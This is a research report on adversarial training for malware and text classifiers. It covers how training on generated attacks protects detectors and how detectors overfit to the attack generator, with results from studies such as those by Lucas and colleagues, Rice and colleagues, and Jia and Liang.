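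Each detector was tested with five rounds of attacks on the same 100 malicious test programs. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector and could make up to 200 passes over each program. An attack succeeded if the program's final score was below that detector's threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate. Repeating the attacks averages out luck in the attack, but the sample is still only 100 programs, so a success rate of 13% has a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. Comparisons between detectors are somewhat more precise because all of them were tested on the same programs, but a gap of two or three points still means little.

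### Guided examples and attack strength

The effect of guidance was far larger than any such margin. Training on random displacements reduced the success of displacement attacks from 90% to 78%, while training on displacements chosen with the network's gradient reduced it to 13%. For appending attacks, training on random bytes reduced success from 84% to 79%, and training on optimised bytes reduced it to 30%. Training on random replacements had no effect, although that run was less than half as long as the others.

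Random edits, like the random nudges to images, probably produce few hard examples. Speed isn't a good reason to prefer them either. Guided displacement and appending examples took at most 20% longer to make than random ones, and guided replacement examples took less time.

To test how strong the training attacks have to be, Lucas and colleagues trained separate detectors on displacement examples from 1, 3, 5 and 10 passes of the attack, then tested all of them against attacks of up to 200 passes.

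| Passes per training example | Seconds per example | Displacement attacks that succeeded | Recall on unaltered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 30% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 45 | 16% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 63 | 13% | 94.8% |
| 10 | 101 | 9% | 94.6% |

Training on a single attack pass gave most of the benefit, even though the test attacks could run 200 times as long. This may be because most displacement attacks on the original network succeeded in their first pass, so that pass already exposed the network's main weakness. Additional passes helped more against replacement attacks. Training on one pass reduced their success rate from 26% to 18%, and training on ten reduced it to 7%. Replacement combines several kinds of edit, and some combinations appear only after repeated passes.

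Detectors trained only on displacements that added 1% to a file's size also resisted additions of 3% and 5%, about as well as detectors trained on all three sizes. So the detectors had not simply memorised the strength of attack used in training. But they had trained on only one kind of edit, and an attacker could use another.

### Protection against other attacks

The next table shows how well each kind of training protected against all three attacks after a full run through the training data. The replacement and displacement rows are averages over the detectors trained with 1, 3, 5 and 10 passes. The appending row is for training with a 1% size limit.

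| Training examples | Replacement succeeds | Displacement succeeds | Appending succeeds | Recall on unaltered malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 90% | 84% | 96% |
| Replacement | 10% | 81% | 83% | 95% |
| Displacement | 15% | 14% | 65% | 95% |
| Appending | 16% | 66% | 30% | 90% |
| All three | 13% | 14% | 21% | 91% |
| "Greedy" changes | 22% | 67% | 54% | 86% |

Training on displacement or appending helped against all three attacks, but training on replacement did almost nothing against the other two. Lucas and colleagues think this is because displacement and appending both insert blocks of bytes optimised to mislead the network, so a network that gives such blocks less weight will resist either attack. Even so, 65% of appending attacks got past detectors trained on displacement.

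Training on all three attacks gave the best overall protection but lowered recall by about five points. It protected against appending better than training on appending alone did. Lucas and colleagues then tested this detector with a separate attack tool that makes changes it had not been trained on, such as renaming or adding sections of the file. The detector classified 49% of the altered programs correctly, compared with 23% for the original network. Some of the tool's changes occasionally broke programs, so not every program the detector missed was working malware.

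They repeated some of the experiments on a second network, AvastNet. It was easier to fool than MalConv, but training on replacement or displacement attacks again helped most against the attack used in training and somewhat less against others.

#### Training examples that don't run

The last row of the table casts doubt on the premise that disguises must keep the label. The "Greedy" method finds the bytes that most influence the network's output, up to 1% of the file, and gives them the most misleading values. It doesn't check whether the program still works, and the changes usually break it. Yet training on these files reduced the success of all three attacks.

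The label is arguably still reasonable, because the other 99% of a malicious file's bytes are intact and a detector that reads the file without running it should still recognise them. This matters for training because the altered bytes should not have determined the detector's verdict. But the broken files also look least like real programs, and the detector's recall fell by ten points.

Lucas, Lin and colleagues largely avoided that drawback in a later version of the method, described in *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (2024). They grouped the misleading bytes into blocks, as displacement and appending attacks do, and altered one program in each batch of eight instead of four. During training, they also randomly blanked out parts of the input and the network so that the detector could not depend on a few bytes. The most successful attack worked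 17% of the time against their best detector, compared with 33% against the detector trained on all three attacks. Their best detector also had higher recall (96% versus 91%) and took about a sixteenth of the computing time to train.

This detector was chosen as the best of 375 configurations on the same 100 programs used to report its results, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Still, the training examples evidently don't all have to be working programs to protect a detector against attacks that do produce working programs.

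### When stronger examples make attacks easier

Adding stronger examples to the training data can also make a detector much worse. The detector in the table trained only on appending attacks that added 1% to the file's size. When Lucas and colleagues trained another detector on additions of 1%, 3% and 5%, its recall on unaltered malware fell to 17%. The success rate of all three types of attack rose to 94%, including the replacement attacks, which had fooled the original network only 26% of the time.

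The threshold explains how training on attacks could make attacks easier. Let $D(x)$ be the largest drop in score that an attacker can cause by disguising a malicious file $x$:

$$D(x) = s(x) - \min_{x'\in P(x)} s(x'), \qquad \text{and the attack succeeds if } D(x) \ge s(x) - \tau_\alpha .$$

As before, $s$ is the score, $P(x)$ is the set of working variants and $\tau_\alpha$ is the threshold. Training on attacks is meant to reduce $D(x)$, but it also changes the scores of undisguised malware and of benign programs, and the benign scores determine the threshold. If the gap $s(x) - \tau_\alpha$ shrinks faster than $D(x)$, attacks become easier.

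Training can make a detector less sensitive to a disguise but easier to fool if the detection threshold also rises. Suppose a malicious file scores 0.95, the threshold is 0.60 and an attacker can lower the score by 0.30. The disguised file scores 0.65 and the detector catches it. After training, the attacker can lower the score by only 0.10, but some benign programs score much higher, so the threshold is raised to 0.90. The disguised file now scores 0.85 and the detector misses it.

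A small number of benign programs can cause this. The test set of Lucas and colleagues has 13,926 benign programs, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allows about 14 false alarms. A few dozen high-scoring benign programs are therefore enough to raise the threshold.

The failed detector scored 83% of unaltered malware below its threshold. If the 100 test programs were typical, most would have evaded it without any disguise. An engineer who kept the old threshold might have missed the problem, because the attacks could have looked less successful while false alarms multiplied.

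Lucas and colleagues don't isolate why the larger additions did so much more damage than additions of 1%, which lowered recall by only six points. For displacement, where smaller changes also lowered recall slightly less, they suggest that files with small changes stay closer to the original programs, so training on them shifts the data less. "Greedy" changes to 3% or 5% of a file, like the larger additions, sharply reduced recall and made attacks easier.

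The length of training also matters. Detectors gained most of their resistance in the first 10,000 batches, but their recall was lowest then and recovered later. For displacement, recall was 89.8% after 10,000 batches and 94.8% after 55,000. Stopping at 10,000 because the attacks were already failing would have left recall five points lower.

### Better results on undisguised inputs

Adversarial training often makes a detector somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs, but not always. *RoMA* (2025), a paper on tracing malware to its makers, cites earlier studies that found such a drop. Its own form of adversarial training, however, improved both accuracy on unaltered files and resistance to attacks.

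Training on adversarial examples can improve a model's performance on ordinary inputs by acting as regularisation, which discourages the model from learning rules that fit its training data only by accident. Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, tested this on the task of distinguishing simulated particle collisions that produce a Higgs boson from other collisions. They cut the training set from about 150,000 collisions to 5,000 and trained a network on those. They then used adversarial retraining, with at most one altered copy of each collision, to train a new network from scratch.

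On unaltered test data, the new network had a higher AUROC than the old one in all ten runs, by about one percentage point on average.

Scarcity matters because many rules can fit 5,000 examples, including rules that depend on chance patterns. An adversarial copy contains a small change that shouldn't matter but that makes one of those rules give a different answer. Training on the copy makes the network less likely to rely on that rule. With 150,000 examples, the ordinary data already rule out most chance patterns, so the adversarial copies correct fewer errors. They may also push the network away from features that are easy to disturb but useful on normal inputs. Bechtle and colleagues warn that adversarial training can reduce performance on clean data when the model has already had enough examples.

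Their attack also kept the altered collisions unusually close to the real ones. It left the distribution of each feature and the correlations between features almost unchanged across the dataset, so adding the copies shifted the training data very little. They did not compare the result with adding 5,000 randomly altered copies, so the gain may not have required guided examples. A better AUROC also doesn't guarantee better recall at the low false positive rates that malware detectors need.

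Lucas and colleagues' results fit the scarcity explanation. Their training set had more than 222,000 programs, and adversarial training reduced recall on unaltered malware in every configuration they tried, though sometimes by less than a percentage point.

Detectors can also lack data on future malware. McFadden and colleagues tested their Android detectors over three years without updating them. On average, adversarial training lowered the F1 score on undisguised apps from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month, but raised a summary of the score over all three years from 26.7 to 29.5. They suggest that the disguised variants prepared most of the detectors for changes in later malware. But three of the seven detectors did worse over the three years with adversarial training than without it, and 29.5 is still a poor score, so the detectors still needed new training data.

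## How a detector overfits to the attack generator

Researchers use "overfitting to the attack" for at least four different failures. A detector may memorise individual adversarial examples, exploit a weakness in how the generator works, learn a fixed template that the generator follows, or learn to resist one family of attacks and no other. In all four cases the detector does well on its training examples, but the kind of examples it does badly on differs. Each failure therefore needs its own test, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

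Much of the evidence is several years old and comes from image classifiers, because adversarial training on small images takes so little compute that researchers can repeat it many times.

### Memorising individual examples

Neural networks can often memorise their training data without becoming less accurate on new data, so engineers tend to train them for as long as is practical. But Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that training this long does real harm in adversarial training.

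Rice and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their attack took several gradient steps and could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust error, the share of attacked images that the network gets wrong, fell to 43.2% on test images partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting. When they continued training a published network on ImageNet, a much larger collection, its robust error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

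Engineers can detect this overfitting by running the same attack on training samples and held-out samples throughout training and watching for a widening gap between the two error rates. The usual remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the model that did best on a validation set under attack. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 images for this and, for a smaller network, selected a version with a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best version at any point in training. None of the other standard remedies they tried did better on its own. Early stopping also made the original method of Mądry and colleagues perform as well as newer algorithms, so some of the apparent progress since then had come from stopping training at a good time.

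Early stopping can end a malware detector's training too soon, because recall on plain malware can recover late in training, as it did for Lucas and colleagues. The validation set therefore needs both plain and disguised samples.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem to hard examples, the images that a network gets wrong most often during training. These images tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, so an attack makes them much harder to learn, while easy images stay easy. A network trained on all 50,000 images learned to classify the attacked versions of the 5,000 hardest with up to 100% accuracy, but one trained without those 5,000 got none of them right. A network could, however, classify many of the easy images under attack without having trained on them.

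Dropping the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy on test data from 51.8% to 53.4%, but cut accuracy on unaltered images from 87.2% to 84.7%. Dropping 10,000 easy images instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.7%. Lee and colleagues prefer to keep the hard images and train towards less confident labels, with the least confident for the hardest images. That seems wise for malware too, where a hard example could be mislabelled but could also be the only sample of a rare and dangerous family.

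### Reading the label from the perturbation

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained a network on ImageNet with a one-step attack, which computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. The network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and up to 88.7% of attacked ones, which is suspicious because an attack should not make images easier to classify.

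The cause is called label leaking. The attack uses the true label to choose which direction to change each pixel, so the changes contain information about the label.

Suppose a detector computes a score of $2x_1 - x_2$ from two whole-number features, with higher scores more suspicious. The attack moves each feature by 0.1 in whichever direction pushes the score toward the wrong answer. It lowers a malicious file's score by reducing $x_1$ and increasing $x_2$, and raises a benign file's score by doing the reverse.

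| File | Before the attack | Score | After the attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | (3, 5) | 1.0 | (2.9, 5.1) | 0.7 |
| Benign | (3, 5) | 1.0 | (3.1, 4.9) | 1.3 |

Before the attack, no detector could distinguish the two files by these features, but afterwards the decimals are enough to tell them apart. A flexible model trained on such examples can learn that .9 followed by .1 means malicious, and it will then classify every attacked file correctly without learning anything about malware. An attacker who changes the features by whole numbers leaves no such decimals.

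In a real network the gradient varies from image to image, so the code is less regular. Kurakin and colleagues nevertheless think that a one-step change is simple and predictable enough for a network to recognise. The effect vanished when they used a multi-step attack, or a one-step attack that didn't need the true label because it pushed each image towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. A network trained on this one-step attack classified 77.3% of clean images correctly and between 72.0% and 73.4% of attacked ones, so it did better on clean images, as expected.

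Higher accuracy on attacked inputs than on clean ones is therefore a warning sign. Engineers can confirm the leak by attacking the same inputs again without using their true labels and checking whether accuracy drops. Malware generators can leak the label in a cruder way. If engineers disguise only the malicious files, the marks left by the generator show which files are malicious.

### Hiding from a one-step attack

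Even without the leak, one-step training did not protect the network against multi-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues' network, trained on one-step attacks generated without the true labels, was 73.9% accurate against the largest one-step attack but 1.5% accurate against a multi-step attack of the same size, barely better than the 0.7% of a network with no adversarial training.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) described a related collapse during training and named it catastrophic overfitting. A network that has been resisting multi-step attacks loses nearly all of that resistance within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data) but still resists the one-step attack used to train it.

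They suggest that the one-step examples are too uniform. Starting from an unaltered image, the attack changes each colour value by the full permitted amount or not at all. Training never includes the changes in between, so the network can end up robust only at the extremes. Here is an invented malicious file whose score depends on the size of one change, up to a limit of 8:

| Size of change | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
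|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "malicious" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

The score's gradient at 0 is negative, so the one-step attack increases the change and jumps straight to 8. The detector assigns that example a 95% probability of being malicious, so its loss is only $-\ln 0.95 = 0.05$ and training on it barely changes the detector. An attack that moves 2 at a time reaches the dip at 4, where the probability is 20% and the loss is $-\ln 0.20 = 1.61$. Training never removes the dip because the one-step generator never produces that example.

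Wong and colleagues trained a network on one-step attacks that started from the unaltered image. It was 85.2% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under a strong multi-step attack. Starting each training attack from a random point within the perturbation limit raised accuracy under the multi-step attack to 44.0%, but that accuracy collapsed again when they also made the step much larger.

Later work found that random starts are only a partial fix. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that they fail when the attack is allowed to make larger changes. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), a random start only delayed the collapse from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

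#### Why the training loss misses it

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded robust accuracy against a ten-step attack falling from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. Pan then trained the network again, saving it every few batches, and found that most of the fall took about 75 batches. Accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% around the same time, so monitoring that number alone would not have revealed the collapse.

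Pan also moved the network's parameters gradually from a robust setting to a collapsed one. Robust accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole path, so minimizing the loss does not push the parameters back toward the robust setting.

Another explanation connects the collapse to label leaking. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that the one-step changes contain a pattern specific to each class, and that the network responds to it much as a backdoored model responds to a hidden trigger. One of their collapsed networks was 76.6% accurate under the one-step attack and 0% under every multi-step attack they tried. Further training on clean images helped, but the collapse tended to return when adversarial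 training resumed.

#### Catching the collapse

Catastrophic overfitting shows up even on training data if the test attack is stronger than the training attack. Robust overfitting doesn't, because the model still classifies memorised examples correctly under a similar attack. Wong and colleagues could detect the collapse by running a five-step attack on one batch of training images after each epoch. A weaker test attack may not reveal it. In Pan's experiment, robust accuracy rose to 86% under a three-step attack while the ten-step attack was breaking the model.

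Stopping training before the collapse saves some of the robustness. Wong and colleagues recovered 38.9% robust accuracy this way in a run that otherwise ended at 0%. Pan instead keeps a running average of the network's parameters and resets the network to it when robust accuracy on validation data drops. No run collapsed with these resets, whereas half of the CIFAR-10 runs did without them. The method needs a training scheme that keeps the averaged network robust, and it failed with plain one-step training.

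The danger also depends on whether training starts from a pretrained network. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), one-step training from scratch collapsed with changes of up to 8, while fine-tuning small parts of a pretrained network remained stable with changes of up to 12. This is encouraging for detectors built on pretrained models, although the experiments used images.

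Training a malware detector on a generator that takes little compute doesn't always cause a collapse. Lucas and colleagues got most of the protection against the displacement attack by training on a single pass of it. One pass over a program can involve many separate edits, so their generator was less uniform than a one-step attack on an image.

### Learning a template

A generator can produce difficult examples from thousands of seeds and still give them all the same layout. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested what a model learns from such examples. Their models answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by selecting words from them. The experiment is unusually good at separating a template from the skill it is meant to teach, although the task isn't malware detection.

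Their attack, AddSent, adds a misleading sentence to the end of the paragraph. If the question asks which city Tesla moved to in 1880, the new sentence might be about someone called Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881. The correct answer stays the same, but many of the question's words now appear beside a wrong one. AddSent builds the sentence in steps:

1. It changes names, numbers and some other words in the question, so that the new sentence cannot answer it.
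2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list.
3. It combines the two into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules.
4. Crowdworkers correct the grammar and remove any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

The attack then tries the surviving sentences and keeps the one that gives the worst result.

Crowdworkers were too expensive for the whole training set, so Jia and Liang used only the first three steps to make one sentence for each training question. They added these examples to the original data and trained a model called BiDAF from scratch. For a second test, they changed the template by moving the misleading sentence to the beginning of the paragraph and taking the fake answers from a different list. For example, the fake person was Charles Babbage instead of Jeff Dean. The scores are F1 out of 100, which here measures how closely the words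 of the model's answer match those of the correct one.

| Test questions | Trained on original data | Trained with added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSent with the altered template | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining raised the model's score by 35.6 points on the familiar template and 4.9 on the altered one. Jia and Liang conclude that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Memorising individual sentences can't explain the results, because the AddSent test used new questions and sentences that people had edited. A weak generator can't explain them either, since the test used the most damaging sentence available.

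The sentence's position and content changed together, so the scores don't show which mattered more. BiDAF is also far weaker than current language models, which might learn something more general from the same examples. In response, *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) varied both the position of the sentence and the fake answers. It also had to give the model extra information about relations between words, such as which are opposites, so varying the template was not enough.

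Recent malware detectors can fail in a similar way. The Android detectors of McFadden and colleagues resisted attacks that inserted code fragments seen in training, but not attacks that could also insert fragments withheld from training. The attacks were otherwise the same.

The test for template learning is to keep the generator's method and change its incidental choices, such as where it inserts material, what it inserts and how it formats the result. Changing one choice at a time shows which ones the detector depends on. If a small change of this kind restores most of the attack's success, the detector has learned the template.

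### Learning one attack family

Even a varied generator may produce only some of the changes an attacker could make. In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) trained a separate detector against each of five attacks, then tested every detector against all five to measure how well training against one attack protected against the others.

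They represented each Windows program as a list of 22,761 ones and zeros, which record whether it refers to particular system functions. An attack could change zeros to ones but not the reverse, on the reasoning that a program still works if it refers to a function it doesn't need. All five attacks use the detector's gradient:

- **Fixed rounding** moves the values by small fractions for 50 steps, then rounds each to 0 or 1 at the same cutoff.
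- **Random rounding** does the same but draws a random cutoff for each value.
- **Several features** switches on, at each step, every feature with a relatively large gradient.
- **One feature** switches on only the feature with the largest gradient at each step.
- **Grosse**, an earlier method by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, raises the network's "benign" output instead of its loss.

The table gives the percentage of 3,800 malicious test programs that each detector missed. Each row is a detector and each column is an attack.

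| Trained against | No attack | Fixed rounding | Random rounding | Several features | One feature | Grosse | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 | 1.0 |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 | 2.6 |
| Random rounding | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 | 4.0 |
| Several features | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 | 3.5 |
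| One feature | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 | 1.0 |
| Grosse | 14.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 1.6 |

Every detector resisted the attack it had trained against. The detector trained on one-feature attacks missed only 7.9% of them, but it missed more than 90% of malware disguised by any other method. An engineer who tested it only with the generator it was trained on would have considered it one of the best. Training with random rounding protected best against the other attacks, although the Grosse attack still succeeded 35% of the time.

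#### The coverage measure

The last column is an attempt to predict this from the training examples alone. Ideally, coverage would be the share of all permitted variants that the generator produces during training:

$$N(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|S_A(x)|}{2^{\,m-k(x)}}\right]$$

Here $S_A(x)$ is the set of adversarial variants that attack $A$ makes from malicious program $x$, $m$ is the number of features, and $k(x)$ is the number that are already 1. The attacker can switch each of the other features on or leave it off, which gives $2^{m-k(x)}$ combinations. A program that refers to 100 functions has $2^{22{,}661}$ permitted variants, so in practice the share is always close to zero. Al-Dujaili and colleagues therefore estimate the number of distinct malicious feature lists that appear during training and divide it by the number of original ones. A value of 4.0 means adversarial training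 included about four times as many distinct malicious lists as ordinary training.

Each detector's average miss rate on the four attacks it had not trained against was 13.7% for the detector trained on random rounding, 34.2% for several features, 38.8% for fixed rounding, 47.6% for Grosse and 97.4% for one feature. Across all five, the miss rate rises as coverage falls.

But this evidence comes from one trained detector per attack, and the attacks differ in more than coverage. The measure also ignores how difficult the variants are and where they lie relative to benign programs. A generator that switched on features at random could have very high coverage, yet the detectors that Lucas and colleagues trained on random edits learned little from them. Coverage is probably more useful for spotting a poor generator than for confirming a good one.

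The detectors' false positive rates also differed, at 8.2% for ordinary training, 11.8% for random rounding and 4.3% for Grosse, so part of the difference in missed malware comes from how readily each detector reports malware. This can't plausibly explain the worst gaps, because the one-feature detector had a higher false positive rate than ordinary training, at 9.1%, and still missed nearly everything disguised by the other methods.

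#### Other attacks, other data

Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, found similar gaps in an Android detector that used apps' permissions. They trained it against fixed rounding and tested it with twelve attacks. Fixed rounding succeeded 7.8% of the time, while a different method of adding features succeeded 27.5% of the time. Two attacks that remove features succeeded every time, but they may be unrealistic because removing a permission can break an app. The dataset also had only 398 apps, and the test set included about 50 malicious ones, so each of these changes an attack's success rate by about two percentage points.

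The same limit appears in text. *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) used gradient-based adversarial training on a reading model and tested it on Jia and Liang's misleading sentences. The model did better mainly because it had improved on ordinary questions, and the training made it only slightly more resistant to the misleading sentences.

### When more examples from the same generator help

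Adding examples can reduce memorisation if they come from new seeds, but adding more variants of the same seeds is much less likely to help. Rice and colleagues generated new attacks in every epoch, so their networks were trained on well over 100 variants of each image, but they still overfitted. When the researchers instead added 500,000 new images and stopped training early, robust error fell from 46.7% to 40.2%.

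Recent work on images takes this much further, using one program to create new images and another to attack them. *LipNeXt* (2026) attributes robust overfitting to small datasets and adds generated images to solve it. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 network trained on 300 million generated images and reached 74% robust accuracy. The same work cites an estimate that approaching the expected ceiling of about 90% would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for the record network. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that poor synthetic images limit the benefit of adding more. Malware engineers have a harder task because each new seed program must actually be malicious.

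Label leaking and catastrophic overfitting come from how the generator makes examples, not from having too few of them. If the direction of a change reveals the label, more examples make that clue look more reliable. If a one-step attack always jumps over the dip in a detector's score, more one-step examples will miss it too. The generator has to change, for instance by taking several steps or by not using the true label.

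Adding more training examples doesn't stop a detector from learning the template if every example follows the same one. Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence for every training question, and each one gave the model more evidence that it could safely ignore the last sentence of a paragraph.

For a detector that has learned one attack family, running random rounding for longer may widen the protection, because it can keep producing new combinations of features. Running the one-feature attack for longer would mostly repeat earlier examples, because even over 150 epochs it produced hardly any more distinct examples than there were original programs. Neither generator can produce kinds of changes it wasn't designed to make. A detector trained only on added features, for example, needs examples from another generator to learn about removed ones.

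## Whether synthetic attacks must resemble real ones

A detector can learn from a generator only the kinds of changes that generator makes, so engineers have to decide which kinds those should be. Copying real attacks takes much longer, though it seems the safest choice. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) compared the speed of realistic generators with that of faster ones whose output may not correspond to anything that could exist. For text, the realistic generators took four or five times as long per example. For Windows malware, the fastest unrealistic generator took 0.002 seconds and the realistic one 45 seconds, more than 22,000 times as long. Few engineers would use the slower generators if the faster ones protected a detector equally well.

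### Three senses of "realistic"

"Realistic" can mean that an example works, that it looks plausible, or that it matches what attackers do. An example can have one of these properties without the others.

An example works if the disguised program still runs and does the same harm, or if the disguised text still means the same thing. Altered feature lists often fail this test. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) whose features include the number of bytes sent, the number of connections and the number of bytes per connection. The first number must equal the product of the other two, so if a generator changes only one of them, the result is traffic that can't exist. Checking such rules catches some impossible examples, but a feature list can satisfy every known rule and still match no real file.

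A synthetic attack can work and still look absurd. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) prints the record of a disguised program that stores a file under a path made of dozens of unrelated dictionary words. The path makes no difference to the program, but an analyst would notice it. Bostani and colleagues criticise earlier Android attacks for adding entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions, because preprocessing could remove those entries, and so undo the disguise, before the detector classifies the app.

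An adversarial example is usually considered realistic if it works and looks plausible. McFadden and colleagues, for instance, use the four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues list for problem-space attacks. An attack can meet all four even if no attacker has ever used it.

Researchers disagree on whether TextFooler, a program that replaces influential words with near-synonyms, produces realistic attacks. It might turn "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy". Dyrmishi and colleagues count it as realistic. An automatic proofreader stopped only 7% of its successful attacks, compared with 87% for DeepWordBug, which misspells words ("pKorly executed comedy"). But *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) uses TextFooler as an example of an attack unlike those people make, because human attackers make much larger edits and learn from each other's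 successes. Sinha and colleagues also checked 100 of TextFooler's examples by hand and found that only 51 still had the right label.

### When altered feature values miss the real attack

Some of the strongest evidence that synthetic attacks should be realistic comes from Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, who studied a component of a widely used commercial antivirus product. The component classifies reports of what a program did when it ran in isolation, including the files it opened, the system settings it changed and the commands it executed. The dataset had 26,200 programs, of which 17,600 were malware from three families.

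The researchers first worked out what an attacker could change in such a report without breaking the program. The attacker can add any kind of entry by making the program do something extra and harmless, and can rename things such as files. Replacing the system functions the program calls might break it, and the researchers assumed that removing entries would require the source code. The changes must also be consistent, so a renamed file needs its new name throughout the report.

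A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error, then looked for permitted edits that fooled the detector. The researchers retrained the detector on both the original and edited reports, and repeated the cycle 15 times with a new agent each time. For comparison, they trained another copy of the detector on gradient-based changes, which often don't correspond to anything a program could do. In the final test, a newly trained agent attacked each detector using reports kept out of training.

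| Training | Attacks that succeeded, up to 1,000 edits | Attacks that succeeded, up to 2,000 edits | Accuracy on unaltered reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% | 99.0% |
| Gradient-based changes | 72.2% | 71.8% | 99.1% |
| Permitted edits | 0.0% | 1.6% | 99.1% |

These limits are generous, since the average report has about 1,000 entries. The difference was even larger for a version of the detector that classified malware by family. With up to 1,000 edits, attacks on this version succeeded 99.5% of the time after gradient-based training and never after training on permitted edits.

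Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that a detector should train on every change an attacker can make and on no others. Their experiment is good evidence for including the attacker's changes but weaker evidence for excluding all others, because no detector trained on a mixture. The comparison also favoured the detector trained on permitted edits, since the test used the same set of edits, chosen by the same kind of agent, while the gradient-trained detector faced changes of a kind it had not trained on. The experiment shows that training on unrealistic changes can be useless, but some unrealistic changes may still help.

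The successful training examples weren't working programs either, because building and running a program for every edit would have taken about seven years. The researchers instead edited the reports directly, which took 45 hours. They used a modified monitoring tool to check that running programs could produce such edits. A defender can therefore skip building the disguised file, provided a real file could produce the changes to its features.

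### Imitating human attackers

Sinha and colleagues tested whether examples should match what attackers do. Their main task was language comprehension, not detection, but the dataset they used has the unusual advantage of containing successive rounds of attacks by people. For each item, a model must decide whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote statements to fool one model in the first round, then attacked stronger models in two more rounds.

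The researchers started with a classifier that had trained on ordinary examples and 16,900 human attacks from the first round. They added synthetic examples made by several generators, two of which imitate human attacks:

- **DI (direct imitation)** trains a language model to write a statement in the style of the human attacks, given a passage and the intended label.
- **ICE (imitation and controlled exploration)** adds a small classifier that steers the language model, word by word, towards text that fits the label.

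ICE mostly recombines phrases from the human attacks. For example, it combined a statement about population growth in Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain resort to produce the claim that Crystal Mountain's population had grown. The language model behind both generators was no better at the task than the classifier, so the classifier wasn't simply learning from a more capable model.

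The table gives the percentage of human attacks that the classifier answered correctly. BERT-Attack is another word-substitution program.

| Synthetic examples added | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| ICE, imitating ordinary statements | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |
| DI, imitating round 1 attacks | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
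| ICE, imitating round 1 attacks | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |

Imitating first-round attacks raised accuracy on the two later rounds by 6.6 to 10.9 points. Using ICE to imitate ordinary statements helped much less, so most of the gain came from the human attacks rather than from the method of generating text.

Even the best results are low, considering that guessing among three answers would be right about a third of the time. People also wrote the later attacks to fool other models, using the same crowdsourcing procedure as in the first round. Nobody tried to fool the retrained classifiers, and an attacker who did might have succeeded more often.

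The second task, detecting hate speech, is closer to this report's subject, but its results are weaker. ICE raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.83 on the round of human attacks it imitated. On the next two rounds, AUROC rose only from 0.78 to 0.80 and from 0.77 to 0.79. The standard errors are about 0.02, so these smaller gains could be due to chance.

#### Why word substitution did so badly

Training on synthetic examples lowered accuracy on ordinary ones. On one standard collection, accuracy fell from 82% without synthetic examples to 75% with ICE and 13% with TextFooler. Because 13% is far worse than guessing, the classifier must have learned something systematically wrong from TextFooler's examples.

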